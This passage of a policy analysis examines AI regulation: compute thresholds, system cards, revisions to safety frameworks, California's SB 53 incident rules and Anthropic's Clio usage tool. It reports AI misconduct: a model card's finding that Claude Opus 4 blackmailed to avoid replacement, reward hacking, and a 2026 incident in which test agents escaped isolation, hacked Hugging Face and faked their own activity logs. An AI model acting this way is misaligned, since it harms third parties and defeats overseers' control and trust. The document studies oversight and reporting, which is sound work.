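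### Changing the threshold or changing the target

A government could instead keep using compute but let the threshold rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a range of 6 to 35. A government could manage that many, but they might be the wrong models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations. A threshold at a tenth of that, 10²⁶, would exclude most of the 2026 Claude models. A rising threshold also stops covering models whose dangers have not changed. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after another company trains one ten times larger.

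Lowering the threshold, as Anthropic wants, would catch efficient models along with many ordinary ones. Sacks argues that compliance costs would give large companies an advantage, because they could absorb them more easily than small ones. His comparison of 10²⁵ with 10²⁷ exaggerates the gap, since Kaplan's figures put some models that advanced the frontier below 10²⁶. Even so, growth in training runs is a reason to raise the threshold and growth in efficiency is a reason to lower it, so any change that reduces one problem makes the other worse.

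Capability tests avoid this by measuring what officials care about. Kaplan suggests keeping loss as an early warning and adding an overall capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. But tests have weaknesses that compute does not. Officials get the results only after training, someone has to keep writing harder questions, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Tests are better suited to deciding what a developer must do about a model than which developers must report.

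Rules could also apply to companies. California's partly do. Any developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations has some duties, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a full safety framework. A rule based entirely on the company would drop the model threshold and use the company's revenue, its spending on AI research, or the computing it uses for all its research. Kaplan's own post supports using total research computing. He says compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. A company's total compute can therefore remain informative even when the compute used for a single training run no longer is.

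A company can't avoid this kind of rule by training a more efficient model or splitting a large training run into smaller ones. The rule would also cover unreleased models, such as the Anthropic model that scored 186.3 in November, when the best released Claude scored 179.4. It also addresses much of Sacks's objection, since a start-up with little revenue would not have to comply. Companies might still try to stay just below a revenue threshold, but few would give up income to avoid filing reports.

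A revenue threshold would miss a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet, and research spending is easier to disguise, for instance by paying a separate company to do the work. Officials could also lose sight of some computing if companies train models abroad. A compute threshold is therefore still worth keeping, but for a smaller role. Company-wide rules could cover routine reporting, and any other developer that crosses a low threshold of 10²⁵ operations could be required to file only a short notice. Capability tests would then determine which of those developers need closer attention. The threshold could catch 165 models without doing much harm, because most of their developers would only have to file a page. A small company whose model reached a dangerous ability with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would still escape notice unless someone happened to test the model.

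## Do model cards and published safety plans tell outsiders what they need?

Officials learn from a compute threshold that a large model exists, but they and the public depend on the developer's own documents for almost everything else about it. A model card describes one model, while a safety framework sets out how a company will decide whether any of its models is too dangerous to train or release.

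### From a label to 120 pages

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and her colleagues proposed the model card, a short document to accompany each model, covering its purpose, the data behind it, its performance and its makers' ethical concerns. Their main innovation was to report errors separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. One example card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate figures for older and younger men and women.

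Developers of the leading models now usually call these documents system cards. The cards have become much longer, and their focus has shifted from fairness towards danger. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has about 120 pages in seven parts.

| Part of the card | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Types of training data, the training process, and the safety level Anthropic chose for each model |
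| Safeguards | How often the models refuse harmful requests, and how often they wrongly refuse harmless ones |
| Agentic safety | Misuse of models that can control a computer, and hidden instructions on web pages that hijack them |
| Alignment | Tests for deception, hidden goals and self-preservation |
| Model welfare | Opus 4's apparent preferences and signs of distress |
| Reward hacking | Cheating on coding tasks, such as writing code that works only on the given tests |
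| Dangerous capabilities | Tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research |

The Opus 4 model card gives officials more information than any register entry would have. It reports, for example, that in one fictional office scenario the model resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs to avoid being replaced, even when the new model shared its values. But the card doesn't give the model's parameter count, total training compute or energy use.

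Test results are also useful only if a model behaves the same way outside the test. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure can fix ordinary secrecy, such as a company's refusal to explain a sentencing tool that courts use. It can't fix the problem when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, because the developer could then publish everything it knows and still mislead readers. Kaplan acknowledged the same problem with Anthropic's audit of Fable 5.2. Rost bases a wider theory on his own ratings of six oversight schemes, which is thin evidence, but his point about testing doesn't depend on the ratings.

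### What developers leave out

In October 2022, fewer than half of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had a card, but the models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) searched 32,111 cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in. Training appeared in 74.3 percent of cards, but limitations in only 17.4 percent, evaluation in 15.4 percent and environmental impact in 2 percent. Coverage was higher among the 100 most downloaded models, at 39 percent for limitations and 47 percent for evaluation.

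*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90 percent of 100 more recent Hugging Face cards. That may be an improvement, but the sample is small and its definitions differ. Only about 20 percent of the cards covered interpretability, meaning how to work out why the model gives a particular answer.

Most models on Hugging Face come from individuals and small teams. For large developers, the best measure is Wan, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported,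 so readers can't tell whether a model did well because the test questions were in its training data.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but part of the fall since then comes from changes in method and coverage. Wan and colleagues rewrote the questions for 2025 and added new companies, including DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, some of which, including Mistral, had written their own reports the year before. Mistral lost 37 points. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

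Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses do better, and score about five times as many points as the rest on questions about data, compute and other inputs, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers can refuse to buy until they get an answer, which may explain some of the gap.

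Even a company that answers every question on a form may not tell a particular reader what they need. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her book learns almost nothing from such a summary. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a description of the data from several degrees of access to it. The lowest degree is a search that shows whether the data includes a given document, which is roughly what the novelist needs. She can't reliably find out by questioning the model, because a model can memorise a text without ever repeating it.

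### What the law now requires

Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of new general-purpose models to prepare two documents. One is a technical file, for which the EU's code of practice provides a Model Documentation Form. The form covers the model's size, design, training process, data, compute and energy use, among other things. Companies that build products on the model get part of this file and officials can request the rest, but the public sees none of it. The other document is a public summary of the training data. Its template includes a list of the top 10 percent of web domains, ranked by how much material the developer took from them.

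California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It also requires a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time the model is released, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*.

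The three laws are nearly identical, but Illinois also requires an independent audit of large developers, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. All three let a developer meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes.

These laws mostly require what companies already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state bills modelled on industry practice passed, while the most demanding ones failed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is reasonable, but it means the state holds companies to their own promises without judging whether those promises are any good. Companies are also hard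 to compare because each designs its own framework, even though the legislature's findings in SB 53 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, a 2026 dataset of rules and cases).

Checking compliance is the weakest part of California's SB 53. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while government bodies check what they say. The report, published more than a year after the law passed, still lists how detailed a framework should be among the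 choices facing California. One of its co-authors, Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic.

California is already considering more than disclosure. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's November proposals include independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdowns.

### Changes that companies don't announce

If a company changes its published safety framework, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The EU's code calls for signatories to provide a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether readers would learn from a company's own account which commitments had changed.

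Zhu collected every public version he could find of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, or how strongly it bound the company. For eight of the revisions, the company published some account of what it changed. Those accounts clearly described 140 of the 392 material changes, mentioned another 134 only vaguely, for instance by naming the general area without the specific commitment, and left out the other 118. xAI made the remaining four revisions and published no account of any of them.

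Companies weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 75 percent of the existing commitments that changed materially. They also added 173 new commitments, so weakenings made up just under half of all changes. Companies failed to describe 70 percent of weakenings clearly, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

Anthropic does better than most companies because it usually publishes a marked-up copy of its safety plan showing every edit. It didn't do so for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, and its account of that revision left out 27 of the 86 material changes. One of the omitted changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework with an itemised changelog, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the changelog.

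The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models did much of the first coding and all of the reliability checks, and the documents included Anthropic's own. No second person coded independently of Zhu. Two further Claude models agreed with the final codes 94 percent of the time on whether an account mentioned a change, but only 76 percent of the time when they also had to separate clear descriptions from vague ones. The finding that companies leave out about 30 percent of changes entirely is therefore more reliable than the headline figure of 64 percent, which also counts vague mentions.

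Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change to their safety frameworks and say whether it strengthens or weakens them. This would take companies very little effort, since they presumably know what they edited, and a marked-up copy would provide most of the information. The EU's AI Office already receives each updated framework within five business days, so it could compare the versions without waiting for a new law.

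### Do templates produce boilerplate?

Critics of fixed forms expect companies to fill them with standard phrases, and sometimes companies do. Of the 639 Hugging Face cards with an environmental section, 542 contained text that matched a template from automatic model-building software. That software also tracks carbon emissions, so the standard wording included information specific to each model, which Liang and colleagues welcome. The limitations sections are more worrying. Among the 100 most downloaded models, about 89 percent of those sections contained disclaimers that could apply to almost any model, such as a warning that it is "not intended for production".

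The wording of a field probably matters more than whether the form is fixed. Companies can't easily use a stock phrase to fill a field that requires a number or a list of websites. AB 2013 instead requires a "high-level summary", and Shen and colleagues found the statements that OpenAI and Google posted under that law vague and brief. The safety frameworks slightly support this view. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to leave fewer of them unclear, while the length of the account mattered less. With only eight revisions to compare, this could be chance.

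### Does liability make companies say less?

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation is unclear. The law firm ZwillGen warns that misleading disclosures may also bring civil liability. A promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every three months, so lawyers have good reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

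Some revisions look like the work of such lawyers. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of the acceleration that would cross one of its thresholds. A later version dropped the figure, though the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". OpenAI made its commitment to continue outside research access optional, but it did so in April 2025, months before SB 53 became law. Across all 12 revisions, 78 percent of the changes made to existing commitments before the law took effect weakened them, compared with 72 percent of those made afterwards. These figures show no sign yet that SB 53 made companies promise less, but the numbers are small and companies could have responded to the law before it took effect.

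The risk of being sued over what a true statement reveals seems a better explanation for developers' silence, at least about training data. A developer that lists the books it trained on gives the books' authors evidence for a lawsuit, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Training data is also among the topics companies disclose least. If fear of lawsuits is the reason, officials should learn more from a confidential file, such as the EU's form, than the public learns from a summary, but nobody has compared the two.

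### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

New York City's hiring-algorithm law, Local Law 144, depends even more on the organisations it regulates. The city has enforced it since July 2023. It requires employers who use certain software to screen job applicants to have an independent auditor test the software for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also post the results and notify applicants. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city defines this narrowly. An employer whose recruiters weigh a software score alongside everything else in an application can decide the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone.

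In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An outsider can't tell whether the employers that posted nothing use no such software, use it in a way the law exempts, or are breaking the law.

The published audits are hard to interpret for a similar reason. They compare the rates at which software selects different groups. If it selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio is 0.8, the lowest acceptable figure under a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above that. The software may be fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them.

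The city could learn much more by requiring a short public statement from every large employer that uses screening software, including those that consider themselves exempt. The EU's database already works this way for companies that decide their systems aren't high-risk. SB 53 needs such a rule less, because a training-compute threshold gives developers less room to claim they're exempt.

### What developers learn by writing

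Supporters of these documents reply that a developer has to find things out before it can write them down. The best evidence for this comes from the 2024 transparency index, for which 14 companies wrote reports on themselves. Wan and colleagues say companies developed internal processes to produce these reports, and each company published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. In several cases, the new information included a training-compute figure.

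This shows that an outside request can change how companies gather and release information, but not that they built safer models as a result. The change did not always last, as AI21 Labs' missing compute figure shows.

In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads then rose moderately compared with similar models, so users apparently value a good card. But the experiment can't show whether developers learn from writing cards, because the models' own developers didn't write these. The employee needed only about 40 minutes for each card, which suggests that a decent card can contain very little that its developer didn't already know.

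System cards require far more work, because most of their contents come from tests. When Anthropic tested early versions of Opus 4, it found that they followed harmful instructions too readily, and it changed the training before release. Anthropic might have run these tests without publishing a card, but a company that must publish its results has a reason to test while it can still fix any problems it finds. SB 53 encourages this by requiring the report by the day of release.

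## Did incident reporting rules catch the AI break-ins of 2026?

SB 53 did not require a release report on the AI model that led an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI had built the model for internal research and never planned to release it. The law does require developers to report serious incidents, including those involving unreleased models, but a state official said this attack did not qualify.

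### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by having each agent try to break into a particular piece of software. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave one another messages and get online, and some then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

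About 1,200 agents used the shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored, because they expected the scoring to include a check for cheating. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

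### What counts as an incident in California

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a developer above the compute threshold to report any "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state can fine a developer for failing to report only if its annual revenue is above $500 million.

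The law's definition has four clauses.

| What happens | Further conditions | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's parameters without permission | Death or injury | No injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" comes true | Harm on the scale of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Right kind of conduct, too little damage |
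| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or injury | No injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Lawmakers had foreseen this kind of event. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The attack fell outside the clause because it did too little harm, since nothing published so far puts the damage near $1 billion. One change to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

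The deception clause is harder to dismiss, because it requires no injury or damage. METR found that agents had worked on ways to fake the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the records it examined contained faked entries. The law's exclusion for tests covers only those designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nevertheless reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Whether the faking showed a materially increased catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement. OpenAI called the whole incident a "warning shot", but the faked entries METR found were small experiments.

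State officials did not think the law applied. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, in the San Francisco news site Mission Local). METR published its findings about the faked records 16 days later, so Snow may not have known about them.

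New York's RAISE Act requires reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days, but a shorter deadline makes no difference if the definition excludes the incident. The European Union's rules are broader. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU's code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is injured. It is less clear whether these duties cover a research model not offered in Europe.

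### How the facts came out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. It had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models had done it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI realised this on 20 July and announced it the next day.

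More facts came out in stages. OpenAI (2026) first said the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. On 28 July it added that they had used accounts on four other services. On 26 August it disclosed that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and getting online without permission. In early July, agents' activity had also knocked out a shared internal service. The security team fixed some weaknesses and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know about the messages.

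METR's report came out the same day as OpenAI's August account. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI. They corrected the account of the agents' motive, finding that the agents focused more on the scoring than on stealing answers. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it.

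In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May, according to Mission Local.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July it disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment. It also discussed a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during the institute's own testing.

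On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in. Its first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others. It also agreed to an investigation by METR on much wider terms than OpenAI's. It gave METR an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information.

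SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's incidents either, according to Mission Local. Even a broader definition of an incident could miss similar cases, because the law encourages but does not require reports about models below its compute threshold.

### What a report to the state would have added

If SB 53 had covered the attack, OpenAI's report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after its public announcement. It would have needed only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualified, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public would not have seen it, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. Officials can pass them to legislators and the governor, but companies' trade secrets may be removed first, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly summary without the companies'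 names.

A report would have been much more useful in June. If the law had covered any agent that got onto the internet against its developer's restrictions, a 15-day deadline starting in late May would have required OpenAI to report by about mid-June, roughly a month before the attack. Officials could then have asked what OpenAI was doing to prevent a repeat. This assumes that the team that saw the agent would have recognised the incident's importance and told whoever files the reports. OpenAI admits that it handled early warnings badly, but a legal deadline would at least have given the team a reason to pass this one on.

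### How California responded

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It proposed defining these as only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not what OpenAI's own staff saw in May. It would also exclude the agents' takeover of some of OpenAI's research computers in July, because no other organisation was the victim.

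Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in saying so, but the bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have found the problem sooner. In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

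The order also set up a group of experts, including Hadfield, to recommend changes to the law. The resulting proposals, published on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and require independent testing during training as well as before release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would also set minimum standards, which SB 53 leaves to the companies.

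Two days earlier, California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A lawsuit is a slow way to learn about an incident, but the state can use it to demand internal documents, including records of what OpenAI knew in May.

### What a wider rule would cost

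The simplest change is to drop the requirement for injury or enormous damage. If the law covered every unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, the state would probably receive a manageable number of reports. A rule covering every agent that deliberately acts against its user's wishes would produce far more reports. A single METR study had documented 44 such incidents at four companies by May 2026.

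Companies would also have to find these cases among many harmless ones. If a company's software wrongly flagged one transcript in 100,000, a search the size of Anthropic's would produce about 4,800 false alarms for four real break-ins. A company that faces a fine for a missed report might send every doubtful case to the state. Or it might search less, since the 15 days start only when it discovers an incident. Anthropic found its four cases because it chose to look, so a broader definition would work better with a duty to search.

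California could instead require developers to report surprises, such as a model doing something its developer had tried to make impossible. Lawmakers would not have to guess the next kind of failure, and such a rule could have covered the warning signs in May. But a developer could claim that it had expected the behaviour. A better rule would require a report whenever a model breaks the restrictions its developer set for a test, because records can show whether an agent denied internet access got online. Even then, most reports would probably concern minor cheating, which OpenAI says usually involves simple shortcuts.

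Fear of lawsuits would also make companies reluctant to report surprises. California alleges that the July attack was foreseeable, and a report of a similar surprise in May would have supported that claim. Companies may therefore need some legal protection for early reports, as pilots have under confidential reporting schemes. But too much protection would make it harder to hold a company responsible for ignoring a warning.

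Independent investigators can discover things nobody thought to put on a form, such as the agents' interest in the scoring, but sending them after every false alarm would be too expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits in six days, and it says a full investigation could take weeks or months. Such investigations also depend on companies' cooperation. METR admits that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its decisions while drafting and editing the report, although it stands by its conclusions.

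If the state could order an investigation, companies could no longer avoid one by refusing to invite investigators. They might keep fewer records instead, so the law would have to require them to preserve transcripts. Investigators would also still need to be told that an incident had happened. Companies could send a short confidential notice whenever an agent breaks out of its test restrictions, and the state could save full investigations for cases where an agent reaches another organisation's systems or a company can't explain how it got out.

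## Can a state see how AI is used without watching the users?

Incident reports cover the rare occasions when something goes badly wrong. Officials also want to know about ordinary use: how many people use AI, in which industries, how it affects their jobs, and how often someone uses it for fraud or to plan an attack. Model cards can't provide this information because developers write them before most of the use has happened, and compute totals cover only training. The companies that run the models have much of the information in their records of conversations, but those records also contain details of people's illnesses, debts and business secrets. In the 2025 transparency index, use was among the subjects companies disclosed least.

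### Following AI after its release

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argued in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should lead the monitoring of AI after release. Civil society groups were doing most of this work and had little capacity. Companies screened some of their usage data and customers but had little incentive to share what they found. Stein and colleagues want officials to request specific data points, link them to one another, and link the results to specific remedies. For instance, an official might compare the number of people asking chatbots about medicines with hospital reports of harm from bad advice, because neither figure is much use for judging risk without the other.

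Agents are harder to follow because they act on other people's websites and use other companies' tools. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses three ways of making them visible. An agent identifier shows that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring checks what an agent does as it acts, and an activity log records its actions for later. Each can collect more or less information. With identifiers, a bank could measure how much of its traffic comes from agents without reading anyone's instructions to them. If the identifier also names the user, the bank's data would record what that person did, which is why the paper discusses privacy and the concentration of power alongside the benefits. Hadfield's register would use similar identifiers to establish who can be sued.

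*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their own activities automatically, which is hard to get human employees to do. It still found visibility limited, partly because agents are too fast and too numerous for traditional monitoring. Software has since made large logs easier to search, as Anthropic showed when it looked for break-ins. But some of OpenAI's agents faked entries in their own records, so a log is more reliable evidence if the agent can't edit it.

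### How Clio summarises conversations

The best-documented tool for ordinary conversations is Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it turns a large sample of conversations with Claude into a list of topics without a person reading the conversations.

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details, so a chat about a named person's tax debt might become "help with overdue taxes".
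2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm groups them.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private details.
5. A final model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

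An analyst sees the titles, descriptions and sizes of the groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. Processing 100,000 conversations cost Anthropic about $49 in 2024.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It identified the right broad category 94 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. The test covered only topics, but officials often want to know about behaviour. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that the published accuracy figures don't apply to questions about how Claude behaved or how users felt. If an analyst asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", the model will report a fault in every one. A regulator who asked how chatbots mislead people could easily get an alarming answer for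 the same reason.

In an early privacy check on 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions. Anthropic arranged a harder test in 2026, after giving three outside research groups results from about 250,000 conversations each. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from those results and failed. They did link one group of conversations to a particular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

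In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success attacking a local copy of Clio, recovering the medical history in up to 65 percent of their artificial test chats. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's privacy then depends on the attack being impractical, and they prefer systems with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues had found such guarantees difficult to apply to written descriptions. The risk seems small for an occasional study, but it would grow if a law made every provider publish detailed summaries on a fixed timetable, since an attacker would know when to try.

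The three research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, chose their own questions, which matters because a company studying itself can avoid awkward ones. The Stanford group found that people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. But the researchers never saw the conversations, so they couldn't easily catch errors. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, which would be a problem for a regulator wanting monthly figures from many companies.

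### Twenty dangerous accounts

The minimum group size protects users with unusual problems, but it also hides unusual dangers. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 1,000 of them seek help with making a biological weapon. Twenty accounts are responsible, with 50 conversations each. The summary tool shows only groups with at least 50 conversations from at least 50 accounts. (Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of a minimum, and the other numbers are invented.)

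| Conversations sampled | Dangerous ones expected | Accounts behind them | Cost at Clio's 2024 price | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 2.5 | 2 or 3 | $122 | No |
| 5 million | 50 | At most 20 | $2,440 | No |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 20 | $48,810 | No |

A sample the size of those in Anthropic's pilot would contain two or three of the dangerous conversations. The tool would drop them or merge them into a larger group, perhaps under a title about biology homework. A sample of 5 million would probably bring the number of dangerous conversations close to the tool's minimum at little cost. But the tool also requires 50 accounts and these conversations come from only 20, so the group would stay hidden even if the company processed every conversation.

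Lowering the minimum to 20 accounts would reveal the group. It would also reveal 20 patients with the same rare disease, because the rule is based on the number of accounts, not on what their users are doing.

Anthropic deals with this by running Clio differently for safety work. It drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and can link the results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees can then read flagged conversations. Tamkin and colleagues report that these searches found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. They also concede that Clio is no use against a single case of extreme misuse, or a plan that someone splits among several companies' models.

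Somebody still watches the users, but it needn't be the state. Officials could ask a company how many cases of a particular misuse it had confirmed and how many accounts were involved, without asking for names. An auditor could check the answer by repeating the search on the company's computers. The count should include only cases that a person has reviewed, because Anthropic's automatic filters have wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

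### Is AI mostly for work?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish regular figures on use, and these seem to disagree about how much of it is personal. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that 73 percent of ChatGPT use in June 2025 was unrelated to work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) describes the balance on consumer accounts as continuing in line with past trends. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) puts personal use of Claude at about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends.

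ChatGPT's users may be less interested in work, but the two companies also measure different things. Anthropic sorts conversations into work, personal use and coursework. OpenAI uses only work and non-work, so it presumably counts a student's essay as non-work, while Anthropic leaves it out of its personal share. OpenAI also counts messages, where Anthropic counts conversations. If someone has a work conversation of two messages and a personal one of eight, half of the conversations are personal but 80 percent of the messages are.

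Which accounts and products a figure covers matters at least as much. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, and leaves out business plans and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably understates business and technical use. Anthropic's figure covers its chat product and Cowork, a tool for longer tasks, but not its coding tool, where personal use is less common. Neither company's figure, nor an average of the two, would give an official the share of all AI use that is for work.

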